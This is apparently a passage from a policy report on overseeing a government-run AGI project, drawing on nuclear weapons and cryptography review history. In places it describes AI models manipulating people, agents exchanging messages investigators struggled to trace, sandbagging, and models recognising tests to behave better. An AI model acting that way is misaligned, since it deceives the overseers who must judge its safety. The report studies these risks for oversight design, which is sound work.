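Hastings-Woodhouse bases her reporting triggers on the labs' own policies. At the time, OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

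But a list of abilities covers only what its writers thought of, and nobody would have listed emergent misalignment before outsiders discovered it. Fast messages also help only if their readers understand them, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand the messages they received before the Hugging Face attack.

The dissent channel would follow a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the case. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow an appeal and let a representative argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous. She notes that fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation. Anonymity might not last long in a project with strict compartments, because only a handful of people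 would know enough to make the complaint. An objector who lost the appeal would have nobody outside the project to persuade.

Her pause rules would let a worried employee have a training run stopped, much as any Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The employee would call a designated senior colleague, who would have to stop the run. While on duty, this colleague would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide if nobody settled the matter sooner.

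The time limit exists because a saboteur could also pull the cord. But evidence of misalignment can take much longer than an hour to assemble. The METR and Redwood investigators could not tell which agents had written which messages until their third visit to OpenAI. Under these rules, a correct suspicion could easily be rejected at the first review because it is hard to prove.

The project would also have to pause at fixed checkpoints, such as before training, internal deployment or giving a model access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If the board followed its own rules, it would probably have to stop the project until researchers learned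 how to write one.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give this board binding authority and fill it with civilian experts. One of her precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its members, of whom there are at most five, with no more than three from the same party. If the AI board had the same makeup and needed four votes to approve a model, the president's party could not approve one alone. But the Energy Department may reject the nuclear board's advice, so she cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of binding power.

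Unlike nuclear safety, AI has no settled body of experts to draw on. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. This would give the project good examiners, but it would take them from small groups that are among the few able to question the project from outside.

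The audit and risk teams would be separate from each other and from the people who manage the risks, since people who weigh danger against progress may start to underestimate the danger. A special inspector general could lead the audit, as one did for US spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. The Defense Department must already send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, with the classified parts removed. A similar rule could give the public some view of the project.

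The risk team would have a harder job because there is no reliable way to forecast AI catastrophes. When Harris and Harris spoke to 12 current or former frontier lab researchers, typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%. With a range that wide, leaders could choose whichever estimate suited them.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but they are very unsure and think nobody should be confident that it would help.

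A merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. It would also end some useful competition. Rival labs have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a reason to publicise them, and a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors. Anthropic's follow-up to the discovery of emergent misalignment in an OpenAI model is an example of the outside scrutiny that a merger could remove.

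A government-run project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling chips could lengthen the West's lead and so allow it to pause later. But China might merge its own labs in response, and a large bureaucracy might slow the Western project. Forethought also raises the possibility that China would try to delay the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

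Security might seem the strongest reason to merge the labs, since one project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. If three labs each had an independent 20% chance of losing their weights to a spy, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project with the same defences would have a 20% chance.

This assumes that spies would try no harder against the single project, which Forethought questions. A project holding all the West's best work would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. If those attacks raised its risk of theft from 20% to more than 49%, the merger would have made theft more likely. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings to protect, and the government might be able to provide strong security to several labs anyway. Hadshar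 and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have a stronger motive to steal and the resources to act on it.

Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about the concentration of power. With one project, no Western rival would have similar models or the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work more closely with the president. Good rules could limit the damage. For example, the project might only train and test models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. But the project could drop a rule that required it to share its models, whereas competition forces companies to sell theirs. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan strong enough to prevent that.

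Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to have fewer projects that could lose control of an AI. They would still have to show that one project would be more careful than several, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

### Letting more parties in

Other designs would include more governments or investors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. It would start with a pilot project, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, training their models at heavily guarded sites. Countries would join partly to get the advanced chips that frontier training requires. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project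 run by one country or by large technology companies.

Allied governments would have their own reasons to ask whether a model was misaligned, because a disaster could harm them even though they didn't control the project. British examiners, for instance, might have a right to see a model instead of waiting for an American company to invite them. But each new partner would also give spies another target, and the United States might give its allies money and chips while withholding the training records.

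The research organisation Forethought returned to the idea in January 2026. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a note, *An international project to develop AGI*, with a draft treaty in plain English, but Forethought describes the series as unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it. On its podcast, Forethought discusses Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries set up in 1964, as one model. A similar project would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, with membership and voting rules to hold the coalition together.

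In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes keeping private companies in charge of developing AGI, with the host country regulating them and people and governments around the world able to buy shares. This is closer to the present system than a state project would be. It might give foreigners a share of the profits and some votes, but shareholders normally see a company's accounts, not its safety tests. Sharing the evidence about alignment with thousands of investors would be hard to combine with lockdown, and the rich would hold most of the votes.

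### Nationalisation after the events of 2026

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. As of late 2026, the frontier labs are still private companies.

The year's events give both sides some support. The Hugging Face attack fits Aschenbrenner's view that start-ups are not equipped for this work. A government could also make all the American labs stop at once, giving them the extra time they seem to want.

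But the current administration's actions in the same year suggest how it might run a project. Its June order against Anthropic and its secret review of new models both concerned hacking, not misalignment. Ownership would give the government more power over the models without making it more interested in whether they are aligned. Most of the specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris propose that it supervise the project and monitor security, control and the chain of command, while the companies do most of the technical work.

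### Whether the project would stop itself

A government-run project could pause without an American competitor overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a major advantage, because the project could apply one set of limits to everyone. She contrasts this arrangement with an Anthropic policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. But a government project would face the same pressure whenever China seemed close, and might adopt the same exception.

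The reasons for founding the project would also affect how willing its leaders were to stop. Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, point out that politicians who had merged the labs to beat China might find a pause harder to defend, even with a longer lead. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt and the United States to keep the option of never building superintelligence. Yet they also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start. China would probably retaliate, and the expectation of sabotage would give people a strong reason to finish quickly.

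Hastings-Woodhouse has two sensible proposals for reducing this pressure. One is to have a separate body assess China's progress, since the people building the AI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The other is to plan in advance for a long pause, so that leaders have an alternative to continuing. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, provide evidence of the danger if it could, and begin negotiating a treaty.

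Even so, the project would probably find it much easier to stop for a day after an obvious accident than for six months because of ambiguous tests. The longer pause matters more for misalignment, and it would require the president to accept the political damage of seeming to fall behind.

### Who would get in

The safety researchers would also have to pass the vetting. A senior lab researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and that a fairly large share were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate and is not specific to safety staff, but it suggests that strict vetting could exclude many people. American citizens could have trouble too. According to former officials interviewed for the study, Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese origin with relatives in China, whatever their citizenship.

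Harris and Harris do not want to exclude all foreigners. They would expand a programme that helps American national laboratories hire foreigners, and they want a better clearance process because the existing one is slow and misses useful information. But clearance would not guarantee continued access, because a government that owned the models could shut foreigners out as suddenly as it did at Anthropic, without issuing an export order.

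Some researchers might not want to join, since the work could mean moving to a remote site and living under close surveillance. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept this because they see building superintelligence as a calling. This is more plausible for people who want to build it than for those who think nobody should build it yet. If the most worried researchers stayed away, the project would lose the people most likely to call for a halt.

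### Who checks the board

The board would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate its members and could probably pressure them. The closest precedent Hastings-Woodhouse found for a board with binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said there was no cause for it. A law could make members harder to remove, but the courts might not uphold it, and a member who expected dismissal might vote more cautiously.

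The board would also need its own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would give it the same access to data centres, information and people as the contractors on site, so it could in principle check a safety case for itself. But the NRC's five commissioners have nearly 3,000 employees to help them oversee 54 nuclear plants. Five AI experts without a large staff would have to rely on tests run by the teams they were judging. If a model had learned to pass those tests deceptively, the board, the auditors and the risk team could all make the same mistake.

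Congress could check the board through hearings and budgets, though only a few members might know the details. The board could publish its votes and dissenting opinions without revealing how the project trained its models, so the public would at least know when the experts had disagreed.

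## Safety review inside secret nuclear weapons programmes

Hastings-Woodhouse's board and audit teams would check a secret AI project from the inside. Nuclear weapons programmes have relied on internal reviewers since the 1940s, and governments have released many of the records. The reviewers were often good at finding physical faults but had much more trouble getting their superiors to fix them. Some officials used secrecy to hide harm they already knew about.

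### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough heat to fuse the nitrogen nearby, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, and other physicists kept checking. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed the best-known version of the calculation at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosions.

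They compared the energy that fusion would add to a hot patch of air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. They had little data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, but heating enough air that much would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

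Secret review worked in this case because the physicists could reduce the fear of igniting the atmosphere to a comparison of two quantities, and because their pessimistic assumptions made gaps in their knowledge matter less. But a few people accepted the risk for everyone else. At the first test, in July 1945, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the flash meant the atmosphere had caught fire.

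### The US Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the office, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology. A fleet commander who wanted a ship at sea could not simply overrule him on reactor safety. Later directors have kept this dual role and answer to the energy secretary as well as the Navy. They normally serve for eight years, longer than most of the officials who might put pressure on them. They control each reactor from design to disposal and oversee the training of its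 operators. Their representatives at shipyards report directly to headquarters.

The office therefore partly checks its own work. Outsiders with clearances provide a second check. The AEC's reactor safety committee, and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed new designs, although the commission does not license naval reactors. The office also publishes yearly figures on workers' radiation doses and radioactivity around its sites, which do not reveal how the reactors work.

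The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a much worse safety record. A coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 killed ten. Secrecy alone therefore does not determine whether a programme is safe. Rickover's authority, strict training and decades spent improving one basic type of reactor probably explain much of the American record. AI labs would struggle to copy that last advantage because they replace their best models every few months.

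### Laboratories that check each other

The United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear warheads since 1952, when Livermore opened as a rival to Los Alamos. Each has the clearances and computers to check the other's designs for faults, and a professional reason to find them. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists for the House Armed Services Committee, advised the government to keep two independent, competing design teams. It also proposed "red teams" to look for weaknesses in weapon designs, with Los Alamos or Livermore leading the review of the other's weapons. Nobody would review a weapon they had helped to develop. If a red team and the designers could not agree, the team could take its case as far as the secretaries of defence and energy.

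The report also explained why old designs needed to be reviewed again. Faster computers had recently made it possible to simulate a detonation in three dimensions instead of two. The new simulations showed that the older ones were sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than their designers had believed.

Nobody outside the programme can count the faults that rival review has caught, because so many of the records are classified. Rival laboratories can also share interests. Both design laboratories had reason to want nuclear tests to continue, and in 1990 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to judge separately whether safety required more tests.

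Since 2002, the law has also ensured that the laboratory directors' views reach the president and Congress even if their superiors disagree. The directors assess the weapons every year, and the secretaries of defence and energy must pass their reports unchanged to the president, who sends them to Congress.

### What Castle Bravo's designers missed

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield near 6 megatons, but it produced about 15.

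The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, when a neutron hits it. Lithium-7 made up more than half of the lithium, and the designers treated it as almost inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons to split the uranium around the fuel.

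The error came from the nuclear data, so a second team using the same data would probably have made it too. Livermore also mispredicted the yield of its own Koon device, which was tested five weeks after Bravo and produced about 110 kilotons instead of the expected yield of roughly a megaton. The physicists of 1946 had allowed for missing data by assuming the worst, whereas Bravo's designers relied on a best estimate.

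Fallout from Bravo reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The AEC's first statement described the explosion as part of a routine series of tests. But the boat brought radioactive ash back to Japan, where scientists analysed it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project ten years earlier, used their results to work out that much of the explosion came from splitting ordinary uranium, which made the fallout highly radioactive. He published this in 1955. As an outsider, he could learn this about a secret weapon only because the fallout had accidentally reached a boat that carried it home.

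### Eighteen years to refit half the bombs

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of the steps to detonation. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see his memo until 2013.

In 1968 the government limited the acceptable chance of a warhead detonating in an accident to one in a million. In 1972 Sandia developed a system that could meet this limit. The system shields the parts that detonate the weapon from stray electricity. Power can get in only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. The system also includes a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, which fails at lower temperatures than those that might defeat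 the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before the heat can arm it.

Sandia's tests suggested that an accident would defeat each strong link less than once in a thousand times. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance that both links fail is one in a million if they fail independently, but it rises to about one in 10,000 if one failure in ten has a cause that also defeats the other link. Two groups of reviewers can similarly fail together if they trust the same bad data, as they might have with Bravo.

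The government was slow to fit the system:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1974 | Sandia urges the government to refit or retire older weapons; warnings begin about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carry |
| 1977 | The first bomb with the new system enters service |
| 1984 | The government begins modifying older weapons |
| 1985 and 1988 | Two official review groups criticise the handling of safety |
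| Start of 1990 | 52% of American nuclear weapons have the system |
| May 1990 | The laboratories' directors testify to the Senate about safety problems |
| June 1990 | Defence Secretary Dick Cheney takes the SRAM-A off alert bombers |
| December 1990 | The three physicists report to the House of Representatives |

Insiders knew about the problem and had a fairly cheap solution, but funding for new weapons took priority over improving old ones. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety. Most of the group's members usually reported to that service too, so objecting could put their careers at risk. The Energy Department's top weapons post had also gone more than three years without a permanent holder.

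The SRAM-A worried engineers most, because a fire on a parked bomber might spread its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Warnings about it stayed inside the government for about 16 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told senators that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three laboratories gave evidence that undercut this claim. Cheney acted the following month. Publicity may not have been the only reason, since the end of the Cold War was also reducing the need to keep bombers ready on the runway.

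Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, the three physicists on the House panel, had clearances and could question the people responsible for the weapons. They were not complete outsiders, since Drell had advised the government for many years and Foster had once run Livermore. They published an extract of their findings as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), but their assessment of individual weapons remained classified. They wanted the government to prove that a weapon was safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

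The government did not follow all of the panel's advice. The panel questioned the design of the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident missile because the warhead used an explosive that could go off in a violent accident. Switching to a safer explosive would have required the Navy to accept a somewhat smaller yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. The Navy kept the original design. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, says that retiring old weapons did much to resolve the panel's concerns.

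Defenders of the old system could point to its safety record, but that record doesn't prove that the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion was tiny. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record perfect because no accident in 45 years had caused a nuclear explosion. Accidents had scattered plutonium over parts of Spain and Greenland, but those were much smaller disasters than a nuclear explosion would have been. Even if the chance of an accidental explosion had been 3% every year, the country would have had about a one in four chance of getting through 45 years without one.

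### Hiding harm from the public

President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in 1995 on thousands of experiments that the US government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. In the 1940s, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most or all of them without informed consent. In 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

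Sometimes the government also had military reasons for secrecy. In December 1949 workers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Secrecy protected the detection method, but it also kept people living downwind from learning of the release until 1986.

A larger internal safety team would not have prevented these abuses, because the people in charge already knew about them. The committee could expose them decades later because it had access to the records and permission to publish.

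The Soviet Union had a similar problem with its RBMK power reactors. The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons developed these reactors and ran the first RBMK power station, near Leningrad. In November 1975, operators there were restarting a reactor when power surged in one part of the core and damaged the fuel, releasing radioactivity. The accident showed that an RBMK could be hard to control at low power. But a different ministry ran Chernobyl, and the operators there never received a proper account of the accident.

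In April 1986 the Chernobyl operators ran a test at low power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw made the control rods briefly increase the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Engineers had measured this effect at another RBMK station in 1983, but the designers had not fixed it. International safety advisers, who depended on Soviet information, mainly blamed the operators that year. In 1992, after seeing more evidence, they gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to pass on earlier lessons. The operators would have had more reason to stop if they had known about the earlier accident at Leningrad, though they might still have taken risks.

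### A safety board with clearances

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), one of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents for an AI board, in 1988, after revelations of dangerous conditions at American weapons plants. The Energy Department owns these plants and also regulates their safety. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, quotes the law as calling the secretary both their "operator and regulator". The Board advises the secretary independently, and its arrangements resemble what several AI proposals want:

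- Its staff have security clearances, and some work permanently at the sites.
- The law requires the department to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information.
- It normally publishes its recommendations, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject them.
- It cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

Outside review can work even without enforcement power. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at Hanford's waste treatment project, lost his position after listing technical problems he thought the project had not solved. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which was outside his chain of command and could lawfully read the documents and publish its conclusions. The Board investigated and reported publicly in 2011 that managers were discouraging technical dissent, and the Department of Energy accepted its recommendation.

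In May 2018 the department tried to narrow the Board's access. It issued an order that defined the public as people outside a site's boundaries, which left out the workers, and allowed officials to withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made. The Board objected that the order conflicted with the law. Congress strengthened the Board's right of access in December 2019, and the Board and the department signed an agreement in 2022 that was supposed to settle the matter.

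The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) later lost some of its access. In July 2025 it had no refusals to report to Congress (DNFSB, 2025). By January 2026 it was complaining of delays, though still not of formal refusals (DNFSB, 2026). On March 10, senior Energy Department officials issued a memorandum that led to some of the refusals the Board reported in July (DNFSB, 2026). Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reports eight refusals in six months, some of which withdrew access that the Board's staff had long had. The Board also said that poor access had stopped it from reviewing the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas.

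Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Department of Energy also refused to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board schedules of highly hazardous work and access to operational databases. The department claims that some of what the Board wants is outside the Board's jurisdiction, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an appeal by campaigners on the Board's side.

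The Board also has too few members to act formally. It needs three of its five seats filled to do so, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Its membership fell to two early in 2025 and to one, Patricia Lee, that October. The Spokesman-Review reports that after a year without three members, the Board can offer only nonbinding advice. The secretary therefore has no new formal recommendations to answer. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Arms Control Association criticises the White House in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) for not nominating enough people to fill the seats.

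The Board's staff still find safety problems. In August, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reported the Board's warning about a June fire in one of the sealed boxes where workers handle plutonium. It was the fourth preventable fire of its kind since 2023, and most of the boxes in the building lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have. But the public can see less of this work because the Board stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports while it and the department reviewed sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The Board has no enforcement power, so losing publicity harms it almost as much as losing access would.

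The department is changing its own rules at the same time. In August 2026 it announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four more, saying this would modernise its sites. In a November letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general whether the changes weaken safety, and expressed concern that they eliminate standard injury reports and formal ways to resolve disputes.

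### What made review effective

| Case | Independent of those responsible? | Competing experts? | Reporting line outside? | Public findings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | No | Some, inside the project | No | Not at the time |
| Naval reactors | Partly | Some outside design review | Yes, to a second department | Doses and radioactivity, but few design details |
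| Castle Bravo, 1954 | No | Little help, given the missing data | No | No |
| Bomb electrical systems, 1974–89 | No | Yes, at Sandia | Weak | Very few |
| House panel, 1990 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, to Congress | Yes, except on individual weapons |
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | No | No | No | No |
| Safety Board, 2026 | Yes, but with one member | Its own staff | Yes, to Congress | Fewer than before |

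The atmosphere calculation was correct even though almost none of these conditions were met, so a programme can manage without them when its experts are good and the question is clear. The conditions matter more when a repair costs money or delays the mission. Sandia had excellent engineers and a working design, but for years it could not make the armed services adopt it. The Safety Board can take its concerns to Congress but lacks access to some of the information it needs.

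Each condition helps with a different problem. Competing experts catch technical mistakes, provided they do not all rely on the same data. A reporting line outside the programme gets a warning to somebody who is not responsible for the schedule, and publication makes it harder for that person to stay silent. These are only a few cases, though, and probably unrepresentative, since quiet successes and unexposed failures may still be secret.

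The US government owns both the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and has kept them as competitors for more than 70 years. A government-run AI project could likewise keep two teams, each with full access to the other's models, and so preserve the rivalry that Hadshar and Davidson fear a merger would end. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's released models. Two teams would cost more and give spies more targets, and they might still share a mistaken belief about how to recognise misalignment.

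### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, although they are a useful warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear attack, and a few chief executives decide whether to release powerful models. But people could use a released model to cause harm in ways that its developer neither ordered nor expected. A weapons reviewer has to consider a limited number of guarded objects and trained handlers, while a reviewer of a public model has to consider millions of users.

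Gibbons also notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright runs the department that is restricting the Safety Board, so there is little reason to expect from his analogy that a new project would have strong outside review.

Weapons physicists had better theories than AI researchers have. They could calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it gained it, and they learned from a single test, Bravo, that their prediction for it was wrong. AI researchers have no comparable equation for predicting what goals a model will learn from its training. But even for weapons, the House Armed Services Committee panel warned that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident, because engineers might fail to imagine the accident that mattered. AI evaluators have the same problem, with much weaker theory to help them.

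Unlike a bomb component, a model may also be able to recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, much as some models in the sandbagging experiment hid their abilities. When engineers heat a sound sample of switches until they fail, each test gives them better evidence about the rest. But repeated tests of a deceptive model might only confirm how well it behaves when it recognises a test.

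Reviewers of AI models also have much less time to persuade anyone. After 18 years, Sandia's system was in only about half of American nuclear weapons, whereas an AI lab may replace its best model several times in one year. But a developer can change a model on its own servers far more quickly than an air force can refit thousands of bombs, though it cannot fix a stolen copy.

Classification also excluded fewer qualified people from weapons work than it would from AI work. Most people who could judge a warhead design already worked for the government or had clearances, and even Rotblat had once worked at Los Alamos. Many people who can study misalignment work at universities, non-profits and rival companies, often outside the United States. The group that discovered emergent misalignment came from several such places, and a weapons-style clearance system could have denied most of its members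 access to the model.

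## Outside review of secret defence and cryptography programmes

Government agencies and academics have sometimes studied the same cipher (a procedure for scrambling messages), and the public record shows what each group found and missed. This makes cryptography a closer comparison than most secret weapons work, where nobody can say what outsiders would have found because they never saw it.

### Five invited reviewers

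In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data but still let investigators with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own permanent key, and under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. An investigator who obtained both halves could unlock that chip's calls.

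Academics could not inspect the secret cipher Skipjack, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, invited 11 experts to review it under security clearance. They had to agree to publish their findings without revealing how the cipher worked, and six declined.

The other five first met on June 21 and reported on July 28. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, admit that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work. They mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The five also ran their own tests, which NSA staff helped to program, and found no weakness.

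The reviewers estimated how long Skipjack would withstand an attacker who tried every key. Its 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 halvings) for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost as little as a search of DES keys did in 1993. The reviewers also saw "no significant risk" that a shortcut could break the cipher.

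Some reviewers were closer to the project than others. David Maher worked for AT&T on a telephone device that used the chip, and Ernest Brickell worked at the Sandia weapons laboratory. But they were clear about the scope of their report. They knew the security of a call depended on the whole system, and they left key escrow for a later report because the government was still designing parts of it.

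### The flaw around the cipher

Matt Blaze was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the NSA sent a group there to explain Clipper. He and a colleague posted a factual summary online, with the agency's agreement. The NSA then invited him to its headquarters and gave him sample cards containing a related chip. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the agency also agreed to let him publish his results.

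He did not know how Skipjack worked and did not try to break it. He wanted to know what stopped people from using the cipher while avoiding the escrow. Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) explains the weakness he found:

1. Before a conversation, the sender's chip transmits a 128-bit field. It contains the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
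2. The receiver's chip refuses to decrypt anything until it has a valid field. But it does not know the sender's permanent key, so it can test only the checksum.
3. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass.
4. A user can have their own card test random strings until one passes, and then send that string instead of the real field.

The receiver's chip accepts the fake, and both sides get Skipjack's full protection. A wiretapper who opens the field finds a meaningless serial number and key. Blaze had only black-box access and did every experiment through the card's standard interface. He credits Ken Shirriff with suggesting the weakness in a public online post in January 1994.

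NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the trick exposed nobody's messages. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that finding a fake took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call. It added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the escrow. If that is true, insiders had found the weakness first and decided it was tolerable. The companies and citizens the government wanted to use the chip had no chance to disagree until an outsider published the weakness. Clipper soon faded, although Blaze thinks its cost and the danger of storing so many keys would have ended it anyway.

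The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher on June 24, 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* the next day, after several hours of analysis. By July 2 they could break a version that lacked three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (simple combinations of bits). The attack took about a million steps, which a personal computer could do in seconds.

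Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on a version with one round missing. The attack uses a difference between two inputs that can never produce a certain difference between the outputs 24 rounds later, so any trial key that seems to produce that output difference must be wrong. This rules out about seven-eighths of the keys, and the attack tries the rest. It takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key, and does not work on the full cipher.

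The five reviewers may well have been right about Skipjack, even with so little time. But their report gave the public no indication that the security margin was only one round, and the flaw that embarrassed the government was in the part they had postponed reviewing.

### A warning that took six years

Outsiders could see the whole design of Dual_EC_DRBG from the start. This method generated the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. The NSA promoted it, and NIST included it in a public standard in 2006.

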